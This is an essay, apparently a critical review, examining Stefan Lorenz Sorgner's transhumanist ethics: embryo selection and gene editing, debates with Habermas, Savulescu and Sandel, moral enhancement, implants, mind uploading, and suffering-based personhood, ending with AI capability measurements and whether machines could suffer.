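Sorgner also argues that genetic changes can be reversible. His main evidence is small interfering RNA (siRNA), which can silence genes. He imagines a man whose parents selected him as an embryo for brown eyes. The man dislikes the colour, so he asks doctors to silence the gene responsible, and his eyes change.

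The biology does not support this. A cell copies a gene into messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for making a protein. An siRNA matches part of that message and leads the cell's machinery to cut it up, so the cell makes less of the protein. The DNA does not change, and production recovers as the siRNA breaks down. Patients who take inclisiran, a cholesterol drug that works this way, need an injection every six months. Sorgner's man would need treatment for life, and it would not remove the pigment already in his irises. An siRNA also could not restore a gene that his parents had disabled, or stop him passing an altered gene to his children.

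Gene editing, which Sorgner mentions briefly in 2018, would have supported his argument better. The doctors who treated KJ Muldoon rewrote DNA in a living child, and in principle doctors could reverse an unwanted change the same way. But the treatment reached only his liver cells. An edit meant to make C less aggressive would act while the brain was forming, and changing the gene back thirty years later would not undo its effect on the brain's development.

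Sorgner also offers a non-genetic route. A deaf lesbian couple in the United States chose a deaf sperm donor because they wanted a deaf child, and he points out that some people with inherited deafness can later get a cochlear implant. But implants work best in early childhood, before the child is old enough to decide, and adults who have been deaf from birth usually gain much less understanding of speech from them.

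Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, argues that this kind of dispute misses Habermas's point because his critics wrongly focus on empirical conditions and on means and ends. If she is right, a perfect method of reversal would not answer him, because he is concerned with how people understand themselves as free and equal authors of their lives. A woman who knows that her parents designed her temperament may find it hard to regard it as her own. Balistreri (2023), in *Should Posthuman Be (Human)-Enhancement Based?*, quotes Habermas on such a person: "For this poor soul there are only two alternatives, fatalism and resentment."

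Sorgner answers that nobody chooses their own genome. Chance usually determines it, and if parents do so instead, they change the child's starting conditions without reducing her freedom to choose. He is right about the number of options open to her, but his answer is less convincing about resentment, because people can blame a parent for a decision but not chance. Sorgner says the child need not feel resentful if she sees editing as a form of education, but her parents cannot make her see it that way. Habermas exaggerates, though, because plenty of adults who know that their parents pushed them into music or religion are neither fatalistic nor resentful. Balistreri, following the philosopher Jonathan Glover, adds that independence is not all that matters and that a richer life may be worth losing some of it.

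Habermas also thinks that editing destroys equality, because the child can never edit her parents' genes as they edited hers. Sorgner points out that the relationship between parents and children is already unequal, and that people can have equal moral standing without being equal in fact. I see no good reply to this.

Money raises a different problem of equality. Scoring embryos costs thousands of dollars on top of the fertility treatment, and freedom from interference does not help couples who cannot pay for both.

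Habermas's remaining objection is that parents who edit a child's genes treat her as an instrument of their own wishes. Sorgner replies that parents who love their child are not using her merely as a means, and compares them to an employer, who uses employees without wronging them. The point about love is fair, but the comparison is poor, because an employee agreed to the job and can leave it. Sorgner also argues that using someone solely as a means is not always wrong. He did not need this claim to answer Habermas, and it is hard to reconcile with an ethics built on letting people live by their own wishes.

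Sorgner's argument against Habermas's distinction between therapy and enhancement is stronger. Habermas accepts that parents may protect a child's health and seek a longer life for her. Sorgner argues that Habermas should then also accept edits that lengthen life beyond the normal span, which are a prime example of enhancement.

### Savulescu and the best child

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu would give the couple more demanding advice. In *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance of the best life*, Savulescu and Kahane (2009) defend a principle they call procreative beneficence, which holds that parents who can select have a significant moral reason to choose the child with the highest expected well-being, or one no worse off than the others. Savulescu would probably tell the couple not to choose C if the aggression seemed likely to spoil its life, and to take either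 A or B if their expected well-being was equal. According to *Procreative Beneficence and Genetic Enhancement*, he also thinks parents are obliged to enhance their children genetically, so he might one day tell the couple to edit the embryo they chose.

Savulescu illustrates the principle with a game. Two spins of a wheel put random sums of up to a million dollars into boxes A and B. Anyone who picks B also loses $100 if a die comes up six. The boxes are otherwise equally promising, so it is rational to pick A. Sorgner accepts this reasoning for money but denies that choosing an embryo is comparable. Parents in a war might prefer a child who forgets more easily, even though a good memory seems an advantage. He also complains that the search for the best embryo need never end, since the next round of fertilisation might always produce a better one.

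Savulescu has answers to both objections. His principle gives parents a reason that other considerations, such as the cost of treatment or their own welfare, can outweigh, so the couple can stop when another round is not worth the trouble. He and Kahane also accept that a trait's value depends on circumstances. They note that good health was a disadvantage for men in nineteenth-century Russia, because it could mean fifteen years in the army. Sorgner thinks this contradicts their praise of health, memory and intelligence, but they can consistently say that these traits usually help and admit exceptions.

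Sorgner prefers procreative autonomy, the principle that any selection is permissible if the parents make it autonomously. He would tell the couple to choose A, B or C for their own reasons. That is sensible advice about three embryos that are hard to rank, but it is less attractive if two embryos are alike except that one carries a painful childhood disease. Most people would think the couple had a strong reason to choose the one without the disease. Sorgner can permit that choice, but he cannot easily say that the couple ought to make it.

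He also argues that procreative beneficence leads to an absurd duty. If selecting an embryo is like choosing a partner, people must choose the partner likely to give them the best children. Blackford replies that this does not follow, because the parents' welfare counts too and people may choose partners they love. The analogy is closer for sperm donors, whom women do choose partly for their traits. Sorgner notes that American customers have preferred donors who are athletic Ivy League students to Nobel Prize winners, which suggests that their idea of good qualities differs from a philosopher's.

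### Whether moral criticism is violence

Sorgner's harshest charge is that procreative beneficence "is violent, and hence immoral" (p. 107). The principle implies that parents who reject Savulescu's idea of a good life have acted wrongly, and he regards telling them so as an attack on their own idea of a good life.

Blackford objects that violence, in its primary sense, means damaging physical force. He sees this as "concept creep", the psychologist Nicholas Haslam's term for the gradual broadening of what words such as "abuse" and "trauma" mean. Savulescu only wants to persuade parents, and they can ignore his advice. Blackford thinks the label matters because liberal societies do not tolerate violence, so anyone who calls an opinion violent comes close to demanding its suppression.

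Sorgner answers that he does not want Savulescu censored. He defines violence broadly, so that telling parents they did wrong is violent even if it does them no direct harm. He adds that violence can be moral, as when passengers overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb in his shoe.

This reply answers the charge of censorship, but it means that his argument against Savulescu fails. If some violence is moral, he cannot conclude that a principle is immoral just because it is violent. His own writing would also be violent, since he tells Savulescu that it is immoral to defend the principle.

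Cutas (2025) observes in *Sci Fi Parenthood and the End of Love* that as clinics become better at detecting abnormalities in embryos, people come to expect parents to make the "responsible" choice. Doctors and relatives may then blame a couple who declined a test if their child is ill. No law forces the couple to test, but they have less freedom than before, and a widely accepted duty to select the best child would add to the pressure.

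### Sandel and unconditional love

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, is more concerned with the parents' attitude. *Should I love you as you are?* (2010) quotes his book *The Case against Perfection* (2007): "To appreciate children as gifts is to accept them as they come". He thinks parents who design a child show a drive to mastery and lose their openness to what they did not choose. He also fears for solidarity, because people who no longer see their talents as luck may feel they owe less to the unlucky. He does not object to curing disease, but he would tell the couple not to rank A, B and C by their talents.

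Sorgner discusses Sandel on pages 111 to 129. According to Stamati's summary, he replies that wanting to improve a child in certain ways does not by itself show that parents don't love her. Cutas likewise argues that using technology to do so need not show a failure of love. Sorgner also claims that unconditional love can damage a child's mental health. He seems to confuse love with approval here, since a mother can love her son whatever he does and still tell him to stop hitting his sister.

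Balistreri argues that trusting to chance makes sense only for someone who believes that God directs it. Sandel says that people can value life as a gift without religion. He is surely right that an atheist can be glad of a child she did not plan, but being glad of what chance has given us is not a reason to refuse to improve on it.

Sandel's more serious challenge to Sorgner starts from the comparison with education, which he largely accepts. He thinks genetic enhancement resembles the anxious, heavily managed upbringing common in ambitious families, and he concludes that both are bad. The analogy alone cannot settle whether Sandel or Sorgner is right. Sorgner himself mentions girls who have to live out their mothers' dreams as a problem, so he needs to explain when parental ambition goes too far, and leaving the decision to parents does not explain that.

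### Compulsory moral enhancement

Savulescu and the philosopher Ingmar Persson have also proposed making people morally better by biomedical means. They argue that human empathy evolved for small groups and is too weak to deal with problems such as climate change. They have suggested that if safe treatments existed, there would be strong reasons to make them compulsory. Candidate treatments include the hormone oxytocin and the antidepressant citalopram.

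On pages 71 to 83, Sorgner rejects compulsory treatment to improve people's morality because it would impose one idea of goodness on everyone. He also worries about voluntary treatment. In one of his examples, other people shun a consenting sadomasochistic couple, who therefore take a drug that inhibits the impulse to cause harm and so give up what they consider a good life. He would rather improve morality indirectly, by educating people and expanding their cognitive abilities. Balistreri raises a practical concern that greater empathy might only make people more partial to their own families.

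Sorgner would therefore tell the couple to resist any law requiring them to medicate an aggressive child. But his analogy with education makes this position harder to defend. Most states make education compulsory, and Germany requires children to attend school even if their parents want to teach them at home. If enhancement should be evaluated in the same way as education, a government could ask why it may require education but not enhancement. Sorgner avoids the question by defining education as something parents do, which leaves out schools.

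### Redesigning humans for space

Balistreri agrees with Sorgner that enhancement is not wrong in itself, but thinks transhumanists are too attached to it. He argues that changing human beings, which he calls replanning the human, can be right even when it improves no ability. Settlers on another planet might need bodies that require less food and water, or that suit conditions very unlike those on Earth. People on a generation ship, whose voyage would outlast their lives, might need changes that only kept them alive and even ruled out later enhancements. On Earth, parents might have smaller children, or children who could not tolerate meat, to reduce damage to the climate. Balistreri sets aside safety, though he notes that reducing height might lead to weight gain and loss of fertility.

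Sorgner replies that he already agrees with Balistreri. Because he recognises many kinds of good life, he would count needing less food and water as an enhancement, and he says the criticism applies only to transhumanists with a conventional ideal of strength and beauty. This settles the disagreement, but if any change that suits somebody's purposes is an enhancement, then calling an edit an enhancement gives the couple no reason to make it.

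Neither of them says enough about the children. An adult who joins a generation ship can consent to a new body, but her grandchildren cannot, and a body made for the ship might never be able to live anywhere else. A child whose parents make her smaller for the sake of the climate has a similar complaint, since they changed her body mainly for other people's benefit. Sorgner answered Habermas by arguing that loving parents act for the child's good, but these cases would need a different defence.

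## Implants, uploaded minds and who counts as a person

Sorgner expects people to change their bodies with machines as well as gene technologies. He writes that computers are getting smaller and entering our bodies, and that "Smart cities need upgraded humans" (p. 30, quoted by Stamati). Smart cities run their services with networked sensors. In *What does it Mean to Harm a Person*, Sorgner (2020) looks forward to an "Internet of Bodily Things", in which chips inside people exchange data with the devices around them. He sees such chips as the latest in a series of upgrades that began with language.

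Radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips are the simplest of these devices. A chip the size of a grain of rice is implanted under the skin of the hand, and a reader held close to it picks up a stored number. Several thousand Swedes have one, mostly to open doors or carry train tickets. By an upgrade, Sorgner means an improvement in someone's capacities, and the chip hardly provides one, since a card does the same job. He also wants chips to monitor health, but ordinary RFID chips lack the sensors for that.

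Brain–computer interfaces could do much more. In a podcast interview with Mason (2022), *We Have Always Been Cyborgs w/ Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, Sorgner gives the example of an experiment by the cybernetics researcher Kevin Warwick. In 2002 Warwick, who was in New York, moved a robot hand in England through electrodes in a nerve of his arm and received signals from its fingertips. Neuralink reported in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials, which mainly help people with paralysis control computers by thought. So far these implants restore lost abilities and do not add new ones.

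The slogan about smart cities fits badly with an ethics of freedom. Planners may want residents to carry chips so that the city's systems work better, but someone who puts freedom first would tell them to build a city that also works for people without chips.

### Uploading, immortality and cryonics

Many transhumanists hope to go further than implants and upload minds, which would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run the person's mind as software. Sorgner calls this silicon-based transhumanism. He does not rule it out, but he prefers the carbon-based kind, which improves living bodies. He compares debates about uploading to medieval debates about how many angels fit on the point of a needle, because he thinks both make sense to people who share certain background beliefs but have no practical relevance.

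His main reason is that no digital entity is alive so far. He told Paić, in *An interview with Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, that life seems to be a precondition for conscious or feeling digital beings, and that he sees no plausible way for such beings to appear in the coming decades. But he does not explain why only living things could be conscious. In 2020 he wondered whether self-replicating computer viruses might already count as a kind of life. If they do, a digital entity can be alive without being any closer to having a mind.

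He also doubts whether a computer could hold a whole person. Computers store everything as ones and zeros, so if the human organism is continuous, digitizing it would lose something, perhaps something essential. He told Mason that there are hints in physics both ways and left the question open. Some loss might not matter, though, since a digital recording of a violin also drops detail from a continuous sound and listeners do not miss it. An upload would have to keep whatever makes someone the same person, and we cannot learn from physics what that is.

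Sorgner mentions, in favour of uploading, the claim that the body replaces all its cells every seven years while memory and personality survive. But most neurons in the cerebral cortex last a lifetime, even as they renew their molecules.

The simulation argument also assumes that a computer could run a mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published it in 2003, and Elon Musk made it famous. It holds that if advanced civilisations survive and choose to run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, simulated people will vastly outnumber the rest, so we are probably simulated ourselves. Sorgner (2021), in *Transhumanism Without Mind Uploading and Immortality*, objects that the argument presupposes that humans can be uploaded. But it requires only that the simulators can create conscious minds in a computer, not that they can move a living person's mind into one. Sorgner is more convincing when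 he treats the argument as irrelevant in practice, since a simulated person with cancer would still want treatment.

Even a successful upload would not live for ever, because the universe will end. Sorgner imagines it collapsing into a single point of infinite density, which no hard drive could survive. Most cosmologists think it more likely that the universe will keep expanding until no usable energy is left, but uploaded minds would not survive that either. The argument is sound, and Danaher accepts its conclusion, but it rules out only eternal life and gives people little reason to refuse ten thousand years of digital life.

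Sorgner therefore reads "immortality" as a metaphor for a longer healthspan, and he told Mason that this is what "serious transhumanists" mean by it. This is a sensible proposal for how transhumanists should use the word, but not all of them use it that way. Beranek contrasts him with the many in Silicon Valley who really are trying to live for ever, through uploading or cryonics.

Cryonics companies cool people's bodies or heads to about −196 °C soon after death, in the hope that doctors will one day revive and cure them. Nobody has yet been revived. According to Talovic, Sorgner examines cryonics critically but does not reject it. This is consistent with the rest of his view, because a revived person would live longer but not forever, and his ethics gives no reason to stop people paying for the attempt.

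He expects biology to bring gains sooner. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, and the axolotl, a kind of salamander, regrows lost limbs. Sorgner hopes that scientists can give people the genes responsible. In February 2022 he told Mason about a man who was "flourishing" with the heart of a genetically modified pig. The man died the following month. The pig came from a company owned by Martine Rothblatt's firm. Rothblatt is also a leading advocate of digital immortality, so transhumanists can apparently pursue both biological and digital approaches.

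### Dignity and the capacity to suffer

If a digital mind did appear, people would have to decide what they owed it. The dominant Western tradition reserves dignity for humans, at least among natural creatures. Sorgner criticises this tradition on pages 141 to 162, where, according to Stamati, he concentrates on German law and its roots in Immanuel Kant. His 2020 article makes a similar argument.

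Kant held that things obey only the laws of nature, whereas persons, being rational, also belong to a realm of freedom. He concluded that we may use things as we like but must never treat a person merely as a means. Sorgner thinks this distinction depends on an immaterial reason or soul that enters the body from outside. As a naturalist, he believes that human reason evolved, so he sees only differences of degree between humans and other animals. He adds that at least a third of Germans are sceptics, naturalists or atheists, and that a constitution founded on dignity imposes a metaphysics on them that they do not share.

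The history of the German constitution counts against this last claim. Theodor Heuss, who helped to draft it, called human dignity an "uninterpreted thesis", so that believers and unbelievers could each justify it in their own way. Sorgner could also treat dignity as he treats autonomy, as a human invention worth keeping, but he cannot accept that it belongs to humans alone.

Sorgner wants German law to drop the ban on using people merely as a means, and gives two examples of the harm it does. Under the ban, German authorities could prohibit peep shows even when the dancers had chosen the work, and his ethics of freedom rightly condemns such prohibitions. The second example, a 2006 ruling by Germany's constitutional court, helps his case much less. The court held that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent people on board, even to prevent a greater disaster. Sorgner's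 own ethics permits interference only with people who harm others, and the passengers are harming nobody, so he has as much reason as Kant to hesitate over shooting the plane down.

Sorgner proposes basing moral standing on the capacity to suffer instead of on dignity, an idea he takes from the philosopher Peter Singer. An embryo without a brain or nervous system would then count for less than an adult chimpanzee. Personhood would come in degrees, and the book's epilogue (p. 186) again ranks persons by how much they can suffer.

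In his reply to his critics, Sorgner illustrates the criterion with a choice between saving two humans and a chimpanzee, or one human, a cockroach and a tree. He would save the first group, because the suffering of the cockroach and the tree is negligible by comparison. He says that anyone who thinks we should always promote plurality would have to save the second. But the example does not test his criterion. The first group also contains more humans, so a firm believer in human dignity would choose it too.

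In the 2020 article, Sorgner discusses a harder choice, between saving an elephant and a newborn baby with a severe mental disability. Singer's theory implies saving the elephant. Sorgner finds the reasoning consistent but the result problematic, because many enlightened people reject it. He suggests that their reaction may come from a human-centred culture and could change. He does not say which he would save.

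Degrees of personhood also threaten the equal freedom that a liberal wants for all adults. If moral standing rises with the capacity to suffer, a very sensitive man has a higher standing than a placid one, and an enhanced being that could suffer more than any human would have a higher standing than all of us. Sorgner is open to enhanced beings having this higher standing and calls them "post-persons". He could avoid ranking sensitive people above placid ones by setting a threshold above which everyone counts equally, but he would then need a reason to ignore the remaining differences in their capacity to suffer.

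Sorgner thinks even a machine might suffer. By his count, about a hundred people in the world cannot feel physical pain, and they are obviously persons. Humiliation hurts without injuring the body, and he calls this "cognitive pain". He argues that cognition does not require consciousness, citing an experiment in which viewers counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. A robot with sensors, such as the android Data in *Star Trek*, might therefore feel cognitive pain without being conscious.

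The last step does not follow, because Sorgner's cases show that people can suffer without bodily pain, but not that anything can suffer without awareness. Viewers who miss the gorilla are not troubled by it, and a man who never notices an insult is not humiliated. Sorgner admits that the question is speculative, because no robot of this kind exists.

### Whether a phone can be part of a person

Sorgner also thinks that a person has no clear boundary. He cites an estimate that our bodies contain roughly 39 trillion microbes and 30 trillion human cells. In his reply to Fuller, he says that our smartphones or avatars, the figures that represent us online, may be part of our personhood. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about the mind in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook, and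 claimed that the notebook works as part of his memory.

A phone can have a place in an ethics based on suffering, even though it does not suffer, if the capacity to suffer determines who is a person and the boundary of the person determines what belongs to them. Hair does not suffer either, but cutting off a woman's hair against her will wrongs her. Sorgner does not draw this distinction in his reply. He writes that the concept of the person "may include smartphones as well as avatars", which could mean that a phone has moral standing of its own.

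He would still need a rule for deciding which objects count as part of a person. Distress at losing an object is not enough, because a widow may grieve more for her wedding ring than for her phone. Clark and Chalmers looked instead at whether someone constantly relies on an object and trusts it without checking.

The artist Neil Harbisson, who was born unable to see colour, meets that test easily. He has an antenna in his skull that turns light into sound. In 2011, police in Barcelona damaged an earlier version he was wearing because they thought he was filming them. He complained of physical aggression, not damage to property. The legal scholar Mala Chatterjee would support him. She argues in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds* that the law should treat damage to mind-extending objects as a violation of the body.

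Chatterjee also argues that unauthorised access to the information in such objects is an invasion of the mind, comparable to compelled speech. This is awkward for Sorgner, who wants a public body to collect data. If my phone is part of me, that body would be invading my mind.

### Fuller's charge of bioconservatism

Fuller calls Sorgner's position a "bioconservative, cishuman approach to transhumanism". "Bioconservative" usually describes people who oppose enhancement, but Fuller applies it to Sorgner because nearly all the enhancements Sorgner recommends are biomedical. That focus would have suited the biologist Julian Huxley, who coined the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s. But Ray Kurzweil, Max More and Rothblatt, who revived the movement in the 1990s, were thinking largely about moving humanity from carbon to silicon.

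Fuller uses "cishuman" for the view that only those born as *Homo sapiens* can count as human. He adds that Sorgner's cyborgs may never leave the species of their birth. Sorgner replies that he has left open whether posthumans will belong to a new species, and that he has never denied that silicon-based persons could come into existence, though he thinks it unlikely in the near future. This is a good answer, and his account of personhood strengthens it, because it includes chimpanzees and so gives no reason to exclude a digital mind that can suffer.

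Fuller also complains that Sorgner does not take the movement for "cyborg rights" seriously. Harbisson campaigns for these rights as distinct from human rights. Sorgner answers that his revised idea of the person already addresses the issue. That idea could protect Harbisson's antenna, but if all humans have always been cyborgs, Harbisson cannot claim special rights for being one.

Their deepest disagreement is about what is possible. Fuller thinks Sorgner ties himself too closely to the current scientific consensus, although scientists have often changed what people considered possible. He notes that secular scientists have kept returning to the idea of immortality. The nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard made the conquest of death a goal of medicine, and the biologist August Weismann found a physical basis for immortality in the hereditary material that parents pass to their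 children. Weismann's idea offers little to anyone who wants to stay alive, because only the hereditary material survives.

Sorgner sees no alternative to basing his philosophy on current science, and he says that anyone who predicts what the world will be like in a hundred years has left science for futurology. He had already broken this reasonable rule when he told Mason that self-conscious digital beings would not arrive "in the next 30 years, not in the next hundred years", instead of saying that nobody knows.

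AI has advanced a great deal since this exchange. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. In November 2026 METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks whose answers can be checked.

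This supports Fuller's complaint that Sorgner underrates AI. It does not show that any system is alive or can suffer, because METR measured only what the models can do. Sorgner holds that an AI system's moral standing depends on whether it can suffer, but he had no test for that. In 2020 he suggested that researchers begin by studying people who cannot feel physical pain, to learn how other kinds of suffering might be measured and compared.
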